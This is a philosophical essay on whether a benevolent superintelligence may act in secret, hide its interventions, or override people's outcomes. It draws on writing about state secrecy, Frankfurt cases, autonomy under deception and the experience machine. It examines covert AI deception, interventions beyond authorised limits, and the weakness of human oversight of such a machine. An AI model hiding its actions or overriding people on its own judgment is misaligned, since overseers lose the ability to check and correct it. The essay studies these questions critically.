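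Sagar doubts that delayed disclosure can work for state secrets, because nobody can predict how long they will be harmful to publish. Bentham admitted that secrecy about defence and foreign relations could hardly be given a time limit. Someone therefore has to decide when each secret has become harmless, and governments give that job to the executive, which may be hiding its own misconduct. Bentham hoped that new legislators would expose what the old ones had concealed. Sagar replies that new legislators may have their own secrets to protect, or may release only what helps their party. A superintelligence might have no successor, since it could hold the same position indefinitely.

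If secrecy had a fixed term with no extensions, the keeper could not decide to prolong it. But this would sometimes require the release of a fact that could still do harm, such as the recipe for a plague. The machine could disclose that it had stopped an attack without revealing the recipe, so the rule should probably require disclosure of the existence and purpose of every intervention and exempt a narrow class of technical details.

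### What people would have agreed to

A superintelligence might decide that it doesn't need permission because it already knows what people would say. AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed something like this in 2012. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than humans, with worldwide surveillance and an army of robots. It would protect people from dangerous technologies while they learned how to build more powerful minds safely, and hand over control to a more intelligent machine within 200 years. Its built-in restraints would include a strong inhibition against doing anything whose results a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance.

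This clause would prevent many abuses. A machine that obeyed it wouldn't kill people for their organs, because almost everybody would object. But the clause blocks only what a strong majority would oppose, so an act that 55 per cent of people would reject might go ahead. The majority is also counted across all of humanity. If the machine were going to flood one valley to save another, the people in the first valley would be too few to stop it, even if they all objected.

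The clause also depends on what people would think of each action, and they might approve of every action but reject the arrangement. Most people would be glad if a neighbour mended their leaking roof, but they might still not want him to let himself in whenever he was confident they would be glad. The people of a town could feel the same about a machine that had correctly guessed their wishes about forty dams in a row.

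Pozen thinks an official who keeps an ordinary secret can sometimes defend himself by saying the public would have agreed. The defence is weaker for a deep secret, because the official can't test his guess about public opinion without telling more people and making the secret shallower. This objection has less force against a superintelligence, which could probably guess much better. But even if it guesses correctly, people lose the choices they would have if they were asked. They could agree on condition that the machine published its records after ten years instead of thirty, refuse because they disliked the principle, or agree and then change their minds.

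Mokrosinska takes a related distinction from David Owen. An action is justified if somebody could have given reasons for it in advance. It is vindicated if it was wrong but people, all things considered, have no reason to regret it. If the town learns about the strengthened rock and is grateful, its gratitude may vindicate the machine, but it doesn't show that the machine had the authority to act. The distinction is useful for disasters that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. If the machine broke its own limits to stop one, it could report this and ask people to judge it afterwards, without claiming that the rules had allowed it.

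Actual authorisation also has limits. Pozen argues that a people can't rationally authorise deep secrets, because they would be agreeing to actions they could never learn about, check or influence. He compares this to voting to give up the right to vote. A people could therefore authorise the announced arrangement, but their vote for a superintelligence that then hid from them would count for much less as authorisation.

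### Dependence and later generations

People might agree to the arrangement only because they were afraid to refuse. Research ethics committees worry about prisoners who volunteer for experiments, since a prisoner may think refusing will count against him. If a superintelligence already runs the hospitals when it asks to keep secrets, everyone is in something like the prisoner's position. Even if it would never punish people for refusing, they would have only its word for that.

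People could reduce this problem by voting before anyone built the machine, when they could refuse without losing anything they already had. If the machine already existed, it could start with no secret powers and ask for them one at a time. It could provide the same medicines and warnings whatever people decided, until they trusted that it would continue. A city might then allow secrecy about foiled attacks but not about dams. If people never refused anything, that would be a reason to doubt that their consent meant much. The machine would also have to leave the campaign to humans, because it could talk people into nearly anything and so shouldn't argue for its own powers.

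People who weren't yet born couldn't take part in the vote. The same is true of every constitution, and Thomas Jefferson suggested in 1789 that laws should expire after nineteen years so that no generation could bind the next. The machine's permission could lapse in the same way unless people voted to renew it. If it continued automatically instead, abolishing it might require a large majority. At each renewal, voters could read the records of the previous period and learn what the machine had done with its permission.

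Later generations would still depend on the machine. They would have grown up with it, and many would find it hard to imagine managing without it. But unlike the grandchildren of people who had voted to forget a hidden protector, they would know about it and have a date on which they could end its secret powers.

### Secret rules about secrets

A government that may keep some facts secret will be tempted to keep the rules about those facts secret too. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee called the result "a kind of layering of secrecy" (openparliament.ca), in which the public can see neither the decisions nor the orders behind them. Sidgwick went further and recommended keeping the doctrine of secret morality itself secret, which Luban calls "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

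Second-order publicity stops the regress by stipulating that a rule permitting secrets may never itself be secret, and neither may the argument for adopting it. A New York court applied a similar principle when the city's police wanted to withhold documents about their surveillance of protesters before the 2004 Republican convention. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *New York City Told It Can’t Argue for Secrecy in Secret* reports that the police submitted written arguments for secrecy and that the magistrate allowed the public and the New York Civil Liberties Union to read them. He thought secret argument was contrary to an adversarial system, in which each side must be able to answer the other.

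Sagar points out that giving reasons can also have drawbacks. For decades, American officials refused to publish even the total budget of the intelligence agencies. William Colby, a former director of the CIA, said that publishing a single figure would start a debate about what it included and why it had changed, which would soon lead to a description of the agencies' activities. Sagar expects that citizens who insist on reasons will get very general ones.

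A superintelligence would face a version of Colby's problem. Since builders could plan around an exact number of deaths, it might prefer to say that there is a threshold but keep the figure secret. That would be compatible with second-order publicity if it gave a range, such as between one hundred and ten thousand deaths, and explained why it wouldn't be more precise. People could then argue about whether the reason was good enough and whether the range was too wide, which they couldn't do if it said only that it applied "an appropriate threshold".

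### Who can judge a secret

Sagar's main objection is that people who don't know a secret can't judge whether it should be kept. That judgment requires estimating the harm that publishing it would do, which can't be done in public without revealing the secret. Democracies therefore leave the estimate to the executive, even though they want to oversee the executive because they fear it will abuse secrecy. Sagar compares this to asking a suspect to provide the evidence.

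The usual remedy is to let a few judges or legislators see the secrets on the public's behalf. Sagar finds three weaknesses in this. First, the executive controls what the overseers learn. Most members of the Senate Intelligence Committee found out about President Bush's warrantless wiretapping from the news. Second, overseers lack expertise, and American courts regularly defer to intelligence officials because the officials can see "the whole picture". Third, the overseers also work in secret, so citizens can't tell whether they are honest. Alexander Hamilton trusted that any legislature would contain at least one person honest enough to warn the public of a conspiracy, but a member of a secret committee isn't allowed to do that.

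A superintelligence would make these problems worse. It would know more than its overseers about every subject, including the overseers themselves. If it told them that revealing one repair would lead to four thousand deaths over the next twenty years, they couldn't check the calculation. Sagar concludes that democracies depend heavily on leaks to expose abuses. A government employs thousands of people, any of whom might talk to a journalist, but a superintelligence may have no staff who could leak anything.

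The assumption that the machine is benevolent answers part of the objection, since Sagar is mostly worried about officials who hide their own wrongdoing. But a benevolent machine can still make honest mistakes, and the people who live with it may not know that it is benevolent.

Aaron Hunter, in *Information Hiding* (2016), suggests a technical safeguard in which designers prove that a machine will be willing to share every fact with some human who has the right authority. He accepts, though, that a machine might sometimes do good by keeping a secret. He distinguishes passive hiding, in which an agent doesn't volunteer what it knows, from active hiding, in which it refuses a request. Either kind can be weak, making the information hard to get, or strong, making it practically impossible to get.

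His proposal relies on logics that computer scientists already use to reason about knowledge. In these logics, an agent knows a statement if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. Designers would describe the world in a precise formal vocabulary, add statements about who knows what, and then verify that every fact is accessible to at least one human, even if the machine keeps it secret from the public.

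Hunter only sketches this, and the proof would apply to a superintelligence only if the formal description captured what it knew. He also notes that it is hard to tell a machine that is concealing a conclusion from one that has never drawn it. Even if the proof succeeded, a different person might be entitled to each fact, so nobody would see the pattern. The safeguard would help with the first of Sagar's weaknesses, because overseers would get an answer if they knew what to ask, but it wouldn't give them the expertise to judge that answer.

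The design of the oversight body could help with the other two. Pozen argues that the diversity of the people who share a secret matters more than their number. Lawyers who learn of a CIA assassination plot, for example, may object to it for reasons that the CIA's own officers would overlook. A panel of overseers for the superintelligence could include its opponents and people from towns that it had decided not to help. They could concentrate on simple questions, such as whether the machine had intervened in an election or missed a date for disclosure, instead of having to work out whether each secret did more good than harm.

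The panel could also let any one member publish what she had seen, as Hamilton's honest legislator would. A government can't allow this for military secrets, because one indiscreet member could get soldiers killed. If someone revealed that the machine had strengthened a dam, the town would lose some pride and its engineers would learn something. The machine could therefore accept much looser secrecy about dams than about plagues, although a secret may not be worth keeping if revealing it would do so little harm.

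## Whether people still steer their lives when outcomes are quietly corrected

A superintelligence that secretly strengthens the rock under a dam changes what happens to the town below. If it would strengthen the rock when necessary but never has to, events unfold as they would have without it. In this second case, it is harder to say whether the town still decides its own future. Philosophers have argued about a similar case for more than fifty years because it bears on when people deserve praise or blame.

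### The man who could only have chosen one way

People often excuse themselves by saying they had no choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) traces these excuses to the principle that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she had an alternative to it. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that the principle is false.

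Frankfurt begins with threats. Jones decides to do something for his own reasons, and then somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts from fear alone, he isn't responsible. But if he acts on the decision he had already made, Frankfurt thinks he is as responsible as if nobody had threatened him, even though the threat would have moved him had he been undecided.

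A critic could reply that Jones was still free to defy the threat and suffer the penalty. Frankfurt therefore imagines a man called Black who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not reveal his involvement. Black watches Jones making up his mind and, if Jones is about to decide against the action, will make him decide in favour, perhaps with a potion or by interfering with his brain. Jones decides in favour for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Frankfurt holds that Jones is fully responsible, because Black's readiness to interfere doesn't help explain what Jones did. He adds that a machine could take Black's place. In his view, a person escapes responsibility only if the sole reason he acted as he did was that he couldn't have done otherwise.

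In *Responsibility and Control*, Fischer (1982) moves the story to an election. Black is now a neurosurgeon. While removing a tumour from Jones's brain, he inserts a device connected to a computer. If Jones is inclined to vote for Jimmy Carter, the computer will make him choose Ronald Reagan. Jones chooses Reagan on his own. Fischer calls Black a "counterfactual intervener", someone who would have stepped in if Jones had been about to choose differently.

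Suppose a hidden superintelligence wants a town to build its dam on the sound side of the valley, and will change the voters' minds if they are about to choose the other side. The voters study the surveys and choose the sound side, so the superintelligence does not intervene. By Frankfurt's reasoning, the voters deserve all the credit for a sensible decision.

### Whether Jones had another option after all

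Peter van Inwagen tried to save the principle by distinguishing a particular event from a general fact. If Black's computer had intervened, Jones would still have voted for Reagan, but it would have been a different act with different causes. Jones could therefore have avoided the act he performed, and he is responsible for it. He couldn't have avoided voting for Reagan in some way, and van Inwagen says he isn't responsible for that general fact.

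Fischer doubts that different causes always make a different event. If the Emperor of Japan had worded his order to attack Pearl Harbor differently, it would arguably have been the same attack. Fischer also objects that the alternative is worth little to Jones, because Jones would not be deliberately doing anything else if the computer took over his brain.

In *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, Fischer (1999) discusses Keith Wyma's defence of the principle, which draws on a memory of learning to ride a bicycle. When Wyma was four, his father ran alongside with his arms around him, ready to tighten his grip if the bicycle tipped. Wyma rode straight down the street and then wondered whether the triumph was really his. He decided that it was, because he could have wobbled enough to need his father's help, even though he couldn't have fallen. Fischer agrees that the triumph was Wyma's, but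 thinks it was his because of how he pedalled and balanced, not because he might have wobbled.

Robert Kane and David Widerker raised a different problem. Black has to predict Jones's decision, so he relies on a sign, such as a twitch in Jones's face. If the sign guarantees the decision, earlier causes have already determined it, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones might still change his mind after Black has decided to leave him alone. A superintelligence that corrects results instead of decisions can avoid this problem. It doesn't have to predict the vote, because it can wait until the town has chosen a site and then strengthen the rock.

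Philosophers still disagree about Frankfurt's argument. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists whether alternative possibilities are needed among the main questions in current work on free will. *Freedom, Foreknowledge, and the Principle of Alternate Possibilities* rejects Frankfurt's strategy while agreeing with him that responsibility is compatible with determinism. But van Inwagen, Wyma and Fischer all accept that the person couldn't have changed certain outcomes. Jones couldn't have avoided voting for Reagan, and the young Wyma couldn't have crashed.

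### Being in charge without being in control

Frankfurt himself says of Jones, "What action he performs is not up to him." Anyone who uses the case to show that people under a hidden superintelligence still run their own lives has to address this. The case may show that these people deserve praise and blame, but Jones doesn't settle what happens.

Fischer writes that "you can be in charge without being in control". He contrasts Jones with a man whose desires and decisions all come from a neurologist manipulating his brain. Neither man could have done otherwise, but only the second is a marionette. In his later paper, Fischer says Jones has "guidance control", meaning that he guides his own behaviour as free agents do, but lacks "regulative control", which would require another course of action to be open to him. Fischer believes that responsibility needs only guidance control.

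Fischer compares Jones to a sculptor. If the sculptor hadn't made his statue, a friend would have made one identical to it down to the last molecule. The sculptor therefore makes no difference to what kind of statue the world contains. Yet his work has value because he expresses himself in it, and Fischer thinks we value responsible action for a similar reason.

This works better for sculpture than for dams. The town may express something about itself by voting, but it holds the vote mainly to decide where the dam will go. If the dam would have gone on the sound side whatever the townspeople wanted, they had guidance control over their voting but no control over the site. Self-determination seems to require regulative control as well.

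How much regulative control people lose depends on how many options the machine would block. In Frankfurt's cases, the intervener would block every option except one. If the town has ten possible sites and the machine would block only the one that would kill everybody, the town still chooses among nine. A superintelligence that would act only to stop the end of civilisation leaves nearly all of politics to humans, even though they can't choose that one outcome.

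Hidden power also affects what people can be responsible for failing to do. In a case from *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, John sees a child drowning and doesn't bother to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. He may be responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. Fischer reports another case, suggested by Carl Ginet, in which a man wrongly thinks he could stop the rain by praying but doesn't pray. His decision not to pray was his own, but nobody would hold him responsible for the rain.

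People under a hidden superintelligence could make the same mistake about their history. Suppose a country never abolishes its army, and later generations blame their grandparents for not trying. If the superintelligence would have blocked abolition, the grandparents are like John. They may deserve blame for their indifference, but their grandchildren are wrong to think they could have abolished the army.

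### Two ways to be given money

When a machine does act, the size of its intervention is a poor guide to how much control it takes away. *Free to Optimize* illustrates this with a superintelligence that forecasts you will make $999,750 if left alone, but its goal is for you to have at least $1,000,000. It gives you $250, and you then earn the $999,750 as you would have anyway.

On one reading, you made 99.975 per cent of the money and the machine's help was trivial. On the other, you didn't steer the outcome at all, because you would have had at least a million however little you worked. If you had been going to do nothing, the machine would have forecast that and given you the whole million.

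Yudkowsky imagines an argument between the two sides. The defender of the 99.975 per cent points out that the machine hands over $250 and leaves, so if you stopped working then, you would have only $250. The opponent replies with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about someone who must choose between boxes that a very good predictor has already filled based on its forecast of her choice. Some people think she should choose as though her decision affected the forecast. If you reason this way about the $250, you can't assume the gift would be the same if you stopped working, because a machine that predicted you would stop would have given you more.

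The dispute is about counterfactual dependence, or whether the result would have been different if you had decided differently. The two sides disagree about whether to hold the $250 or the machine's policy fixed when they imagine the different decision. Holding the policy fixed makes more sense for a protector that watches people all their lives, since it can add more money later if they stop working. The choice is less clear when a machine gives money once and then leaves.

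Now suppose the machine's policy is to give everybody $1,000,000 and let them keep whatever they earn as well. If you earn the same amount under either policy, the results are:

| What you earn | Total if the machine tops you up to $1,000,000 | Total if it gives everyone $1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $400,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,400,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
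| $1,200,000 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

Earning $999,750 instead of $400,000 makes someone no richer under the top-up but $599,750 richer under the flat gift. At the higher income, the flat gift gives her four thousand times as much as the top-up, yet her total depends far more on what she does. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the critic of the $250 accepts this conclusion, saying that the second machine helped more but constrained your destiny less.

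The last row shows that the top-up is a floor, not a fixed result. A woman who earns $1,200,000 gets nothing from the machine, which is only a counterfactual intervener in her case. She couldn't have finished with less than a million, but every dollar above that depends on her. A low floor would hardly affect most people's control over their income. A floor above almost everything people could earn would leave them almost no control over their income, although they would still decide how to spend their days.

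Yudkowsky also considers a machine that gives you $1,000,000 because it wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The gift and your final total are the same as under the flat policy, but his critic who objects to the $250 objects to this too. The other side finds it strange that your freedom should depend on the machine's reasons when its actions are the same.

A commenter on *Free to Optimize* explains more simply that the two machines would act differently if you worked less. If you earned only $400,000, the flat-gift machine would still give you $1,000,000, while the one aiming at an exact total would give you $1,599,750. Another comment suggests asking whether the difference between the possible results is proportional to the difference between your possible actions. This test is useful because people don't have to know what the machine is thinking, although they would still need to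 know what it would have done.

If a superintelligence secretly keeps every dam standing, a town that pays for a careful survey gets the same result as a town that doesn't. If it instead gives every town better cement, which might take far more effort than strengthening one patch of rock, all the dams are stronger, but careful towns still have safer dams than careless ones. Yudkowsky's proposal for a world with better, stable rules has the same advantage over rescuing people one by one.

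### What telling people changes

If the machine announces its policy, the table's figures stay the same for given earnings. Someone who earns $400,000 or $999,750 still finishes with $1,000,000 under a top-up, and with $1,400,000 or $1,999,750 respectively under a flat gift. The announcement changes what she believes, and so what she can plan. It may also lead her to earn a different amount, but that moves her to another row of the same table.

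Secrecy and loss of control are therefore separate wrongs, and a superintelligence can cause either without the other. If it disguises the flat gift as an inheritance from a distant cousin, it deceives her about where the money came from, but her own work still adds to her total. If it openly tops her up, it deceives nobody, but she no longer controls her total when her own work would leave her below the floor. A secret top-up deceives her and also takes away that control, and announcing the flat gift avoids both wrongs.

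This is a problem for both sides of the argument about hiding. Supporters of declared limits can't claim that openness restores the control a machine's policy removes. If the machine announced that it would make every dam stand, the town would know the truth about its dam but still couldn't have one that failed. It also won't do for defenders of hiding to argue that people keep control as long as they feel they have it. A woman who works evenings and weekends to raise her earnings from $400,000 to $999,750 may feel entirely responsible for her wealth, but if the machine secretly tops her up to the same total however much she works, she has given up years of free time for no extra money.

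Her case also shows why the two wrongs are worse together. Under the disguised inheritance, she is wrong about her past but right that another dollar of earnings will make her a dollar richer. The secret top-up leaves her wrong about what her own work does, and the machine keeps her working hard by letting her believe it. She might have turned down a $400,000 job she would have enjoyed because she thought it would leave her $599,750 poorer.

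A declared floor lets her take the job she likes, or start a risky company, because she knows what will happen if it fails. She can also argue that the floor is too high or too low. Most importantly, she can ask the machine to leave her out, which she couldn't do if she didn't know about the floor. If it agrees, her total again depends on her own earnings, all the way down to zero.

A town could likewise ask the machine not to repair its dams, perhaps after setting aside money for its own inspectors. Declaring its repairs wouldn't in itself have given the town back control, but it would have let the town ask for it. Republican theorists would point out that the machine could refuse. A benevolent machine should also limit how far it agrees, because people downstream who never asked to lose their protection might drown. It could more easily agree to let an individual give up her own guaranteed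 income.

### Achievement over a safety net

Even people who don't mind losing control over a result may want to have achieved it. The philosopher Gwen Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that ends in a product. *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017) explains that this excludes winning the lottery. Buying a ticket leads to the prize, and winning is hard in the sense of being extremely unlikely, but the winner succeeds through luck, not skill.

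In the first case, a town surveys its valley properly, finds sound rock and builds a good dam. A superintelligence would have prevented any breach, but it never has to act. The town's work was difficult and competent, and it produced the dam. Bradford's definition doesn't require that failure was possible, so the dam seems to be the town's achievement. Fischer's view of the bicycle ride supports the same answer, because the way the town built the dam makes the success its own.

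But how difficult the engineers' task was depends on what "difficult" means. Von Kriegstein (2019), in *On Being Difficult*, reports that Bradford measures difficulty by how much intense effort a task takes, and argues that this account leaves something out. The engineers' effort was the same with or without a hidden protector. If difficulty also includes the risk of failing, the protector made their task easier than they thought, and some of their pride is based on a mistake. Similarly, a mountaineer who learned that an invisible net had hung beneath her would still have climbed the mountain, but she might stop saying she had risked her life.

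The result is different if the machine had to strengthen the rock. The townspeople may have worked just as hard, but their competence doesn't explain why the dam is standing. Epoché Magazine's *How to Drive a Car* quotes Bradford's requirement that an achiever have "the right sort of understanding about the final product". Engineers who wrongly believe the rock was sound lack that understanding, because they don't know what holds their dam up. They have achieved something, perhaps an elegant spillway, but they have not achieved a safe dam.

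The comparison with money can mislead, because a tiny correction can take away very little of one achievement and nearly all of another. Earnings add up, so a woman who received $250 from the machine can still be proud of earning $999,750. But a dam either holds or doesn't. If a town got 99.975 per cent of the design right but might have flooded without the machine's help, it makes little sense to credit the town with 99.975 per cent of a dam that held.

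A defender of hidden help might answer that the effort matters most. Bradford (2012) argues in *The Value of Achievements* that an achievement has value beyond its product. Difficulty is valuable in itself because it exercises the will, which she counts among the characteristic human capacities. The engineers exercised their wills whether or not the machine later touched the rock. Letting the dam fail would have killed people without making anyone's effort more admirable.

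This is a good reply, but it leaves out part of Bradford's view. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she thinks that an achievement exercises the will and the ability to respond to reasons together, and that the combination is worth more than its parts. The engineers' reasoning failed where the dam's safety depended on it. *Not Always Worth the Effort* (2019) argues that Bradford focuses too narrowly on the will, and that achievements can express any of a range of human capacities. On that view, the defender could also value the engineers' imagination or their patience with one another, but the dam's safety still wouldn't be their doing.

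Telling people that a machine may rescue them can affect whether they know which achievements are theirs, though it can't turn a rescued dam into an achievement. Wyma could ask his father whether he had tightened his grip. People in a town with a fully hidden protector have no reason to ask, so they will be as proud of a rescued dam as of one they built well. If the machine admits that it sometimes helps but won't say where, a dam that needed no help is still the town's own achievement, but its people can't be sure of that until the machine opens its records.

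## Whether people can govern themselves without knowing their situation

A superintelligence that hides and never intervenes takes no achievement away from anyone, but it leaves people to make all their decisions without knowing about the most powerful agent in their world. Whether this undermines their self-government depends on why knowing one's situation matters, and there are several possible reasons.

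One possible reason that knowing one's situation matters is that the knowledge is useful. A town that knows its rock is unsafe to build on can build elsewhere. If this is the only reason, ignorance does harm only when it leads to a worse result, and a benevolent machine can prevent that harm by making sure the result is no worse. Another possibility is that autonomy requires knowledge, so that a decision people make in ignorance isn't fully their own even if it turns out well. Understanding the world one lives in may also be good in itself, even when there is nothing to decide. A bedridden man who can't change anything in his life may still lose something if he is wrong about whether his wife loves him.

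The weakest objection to hiding is that knowledge is useful, because the machine can always make up for what people lose by not knowing. It can't do this if ignorance makes their decisions less their own, or if understanding the world is valuable in itself.

### The ruler whose staff choose what he hears

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele describes a ruler whose staff control the information that reaches him. Such a ruler may be thoughtful, strong-willed and self-controlled, and may make every decision himself. But he doesn't really rule, because his staff can steer his decisions by choosing what to tell him. If they wanted a war, they could tell him that enemy troops were gathering on the border, and he would order the attack they had planned.

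Mele's *Autonomy and Beliefs* (2022) takes the same view of private decisions. In his example, a swindler deceives a woman into investing her savings with him, and she loses everything. She chose to invest, but Mele thinks we can correctly say that she didn't do so autonomously. Suzy Killmister's "Autonomy and False Beliefs" (2013) argues that if a person is mistaken in certain ways about the action she is considering, no amount of reflection will make it autonomous.

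A weaker requirement is that people be good at finding things out. Mogensen assumes in *Once More Without Feeling*, citing Mele and Killmister, that an autonomous agent is reasonably competent at learning about her world, her options and their consequences. The ruler may well have this competence, since he can read reports and ask sensible questions, but it doesn't help him because his staff write the reports. People under a hidden superintelligence may likewise be excellent at investigating and still find nothing, because the machine is better at hiding than they are at looking.

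Other philosophers think false beliefs matter less. In *Beyond History*, Weimer (2009) argues that Mele confuses acting autonomously with acting effectively. Weimer thinks an autonomous person must be able to decide for herself whether and how to act on her values, but her actions don't have to succeed.

Taylor, in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, goes further and denies that false beliefs reduce autonomy at all. He gives the example of Seamus, a Scot who has seen raccoons only in cartoons and thinks they weigh a few ounces. When Seamus meets ordinary raccoons in America, he calls the police to report monsters. Taylor thinks the decision to call was still his own, because whether Seamus directs himself depends on facts about him, not about raccoons. Taylor also mentions Jehovah's Witnesses, who refuse blood transfusions because they think the Bible forbids them,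 and Catholics, who don't think so. At least one group is mistaken, but both seem to make their own medical decisions.

Taylor still thinks deception can take away autonomy, and compares three doctors to explain how. Their patient will take a blood pressure medicine only if it has no sexual side effects, but it does have them. The first doctor knows this and lies because she has decided he should take it. The second sincerely believes it has no such effects. The third knows about them but gives him someone else's incomplete list, which she is too lazy to correct. She doesn't care whether he takes the medicine and would tell him the truth if he asked. The patient acts on the same false belief in each case, but Taylor holds that only the first doctor usurps his autonomy, because only she sets out to control his decision.

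Jovchevski similarly argues in *False Beliefs and the Epistemic Conditions for Autonomy* that a false belief isn't enough on its own to make an action non-autonomous, but that it is enough if another person meant it to make the believer worse at choosing means to their ends.

### Whether it matters who keeps people ignorant

A defender of covert restraint can reply, as Susan Calvin did in Asimov's story, that people have always been subject to forces they didn't understand. Medieval farmers, for example, knew nothing of the bacteria that caused the plague. If people can govern themselves only when they understand their situation, they have never governed themselves, and a secret superintelligence would be just one more unknown cause among many.

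An example by Tom Dougherty, which Taylor discusses, is a good reply to the view that an important false belief is enough to make a decision non-autonomous. Candace asks Courtney to store some antique skis. Courtney won't store anything that once belonged to a dictator, but she agrees because she doesn't know the skis were Stalin's. Candace might know this and keep quiet, or she might have no idea. Courtney believes the same things in both cases, so if her ignorance alone makes her decision non-autonomous, it does so equally in both. By the same reasoning, a ruler who hasn't heard about an approaching drought is no more autonomous than one whose staff are hiding it from him, which few people would accept.

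Taylor would say that the difference lies in what the staff intend. Their intentions also affect which facts the ruler misses. Staff who want the granaries kept shut will hide a drought from a ruler who would open them on hearing of it, but they don't need to hide it from one who would keep them shut anyway. A drought that nobody has noticed is just as likely to surprise either ruler. People who impose ignorance can therefore hide exactly the facts that would change someone's mind, whereas natural ignorance is haphazard.

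People can also usually overcome natural ignorance by investigating. Weimer argues that a person holds a value autonomously only if she is ready and able to review it when new evidence gives her reason to, and to give it up if she then judges that best. He uses Mele's example of Alice, an addiction specialist who deliberately makes herself dependent on heroin in order to study it. When she realises that the experiment is too dangerous, she can't get rid of the desire. People under a hidden superintelligence, unlike Alice, meet Weimer's condition, because they would gladly reconsider their belief that they manage alone if they had evidence against it. But the superintelligence makes sure that they never get such evidence, and the condition was designed to identify faults in the person, not in the evidence available to her. Farmers who didn't know what caused the plague were equally ready to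 change their minds, but nobody was hiding the evidence from them, and their descendants discovered the bacteria.

How closely a hidden superintelligence resembles the ruler's staff depends on why it hides. If it wants the town to build its dam on one side of the valley and conceals facts that would lead the town to choose the other, it is doing what the staff do. If it hides so that people will go on making up their own minds, it cares how they decide but has no preferred outcome. This isn't clearly objectionable under Taylor's test, although the superintelligence is hardly as indifferent as the lazy doctor. It remains open whether hiding for this reason is still manipulation.

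A hidden machine keeps an option from people even if it never acts, because they could have asked it to inspect their rock. Taylor considers a man who agrees to date Jill without knowing that Jack, whom he would have preferred, is also willing. Taylor thinks the man's choice is still autonomous, since otherwise hardly anyone who missed a better option would choose autonomously. If that is right, a town that doesn't know it could have consulted a superintelligence still makes its own decision about the dam. The man's choice would be harder to call autonomous if Jill had been intercepting Jack's letters.

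Taylor sets a higher standard for consent than for autonomy. In one of his examples, a woman who believes that nobody should deliberately cut human skin agrees to a lung biopsy, thinking it involves only a tube down her throat. She makes the decision herself, but she can rightly say afterward that she never consented to an incision. Similarly, people who are content with life under a hidden protector haven't consented to having one.

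The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception* reports Julie Kirsch's suggestion that a person who cares more about happiness than truth may express her autonomy by deliberately deceiving herself. People who voted to forget a superintelligence could be doing the same. The article also reports Marcia Baron's worry that self-deception gradually damages the way people form beliefs, so these voters may lose more than the one truth they meant to give up.

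### The tank and the managed world

Many philosophers who think contact with reality is good in itself rely on a thought experiment in Nozick's *The Experience Machine* (1974). Neuropsychologists float you in a tank and stimulate your brain so that you seem to be making a friend or writing a great novel. Every two years, you come out briefly to choose the next two years of experiences from a library. Inside the tank, you believe everything is really happening. Nozick expected people to refuse this life. They want to really do things and to be a certain sort of person, and someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly. Many also want to stay open to a reality deeper than anything people can construct.

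Life under a hidden superintelligence satisfies most of these wishes. The town builds a real dam in a real valley, and its mayor can be brave or cowardly. So even if spending one's life in the tank would be terrible, living in a real world that somebody secretly manages may not be.

Another of Nozick's examples, the "result machine," is closer to this case. It would produce in the world any result you would have produced yourself. Nozick was most disturbed that such machines would live our lives for us. A superintelligence that keeps every dam standing goes further, since it produces results that the town could not have produced.

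In 1989, Nozick described a man whose great satisfactions all rest on deception. He is proud of his art, but the critics only pretend to admire it. His partner has secret affairs and his children detest him, and he never finds out. Nozick thought few of us would wish such a life on our own children, however happy it felt. Unlike the person in the tank, this man lives and acts in the real world, but the beliefs that make him happy are false. Townspeople who take pride in having built a safe dam are in a similar position if the machine has secretly strengthened the rock under it.

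If the superintelligence never acts, people's mistake is much smaller. Their dams hold or fail for the reasons they think. They are wrong only in believing that no greater mind exists, which matters more to people who take pride in being the cleverest creatures on Earth than to those who have never thought about it. Nozick also considered a tank in which everyone shares the same illusion, and found it less objectionable than being alone in one, but still objectionable. People under a hidden superintelligence all share the same mistake, so none of them is secretly mocked by other people who know the truth.

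### What people choose when researchers ask them

Nozick only guessed what people would choose, and most philosophers accepted his guess for decades. Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested it by surveying first-year philosophy and marketing students. Each student read one of seven scenarios, including Nozick's own. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven tested a shorter version in 2018, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*.

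Felipe De Brigard had already reversed the question in 2010, when he asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine that they were already in a machine and decide whether to leave. The McConnell Center's *A Response to Experience Machine* (2022) quotes some of his wording. An official apologises for connecting the student by mistake instead of somebody else. The student can go back to "your real life" or stay connected, in which case the staff will erase the memory of the conversation. De Brigard varied what he told students about their lives outside the machine.

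Basil Smith criticised these experiments in 2011 for their small groups and lack of detail about the procedure. He gave a scenario like one of De Brigard's to people from a wider range of backgrounds in two countries, which makes his study the nearest thing to a replication. In 2017 Richard Rowland asked people to compare two equally happy lives that a stranger might lead, one real and one in a machine.

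| Study | Choice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Enter a machine, in Nozick's 1974 wording | 84% preferred reality |
| Hindriks and Douven | Enter a machine, in a shorter wording | 71% preferred reality |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for a worse real life | 13% preferred reality |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for a real life quite unlike the present one | 59% preferred to stay |
| Smith | Leave the machine and start a new life in reality | 71% preferred to stay |
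| Weijers | Choose for a stranger who has already spent half his life in a machine | 55% preferred the machine |
| Rowland | Choose between equally happy lives for a stranger | Over 90% preferred reality |

Most people want to stay where they are, whether they imagine themselves inside or outside the experience machine. De Brigard attributes this to status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), he adds that people may also be avoiding risk.

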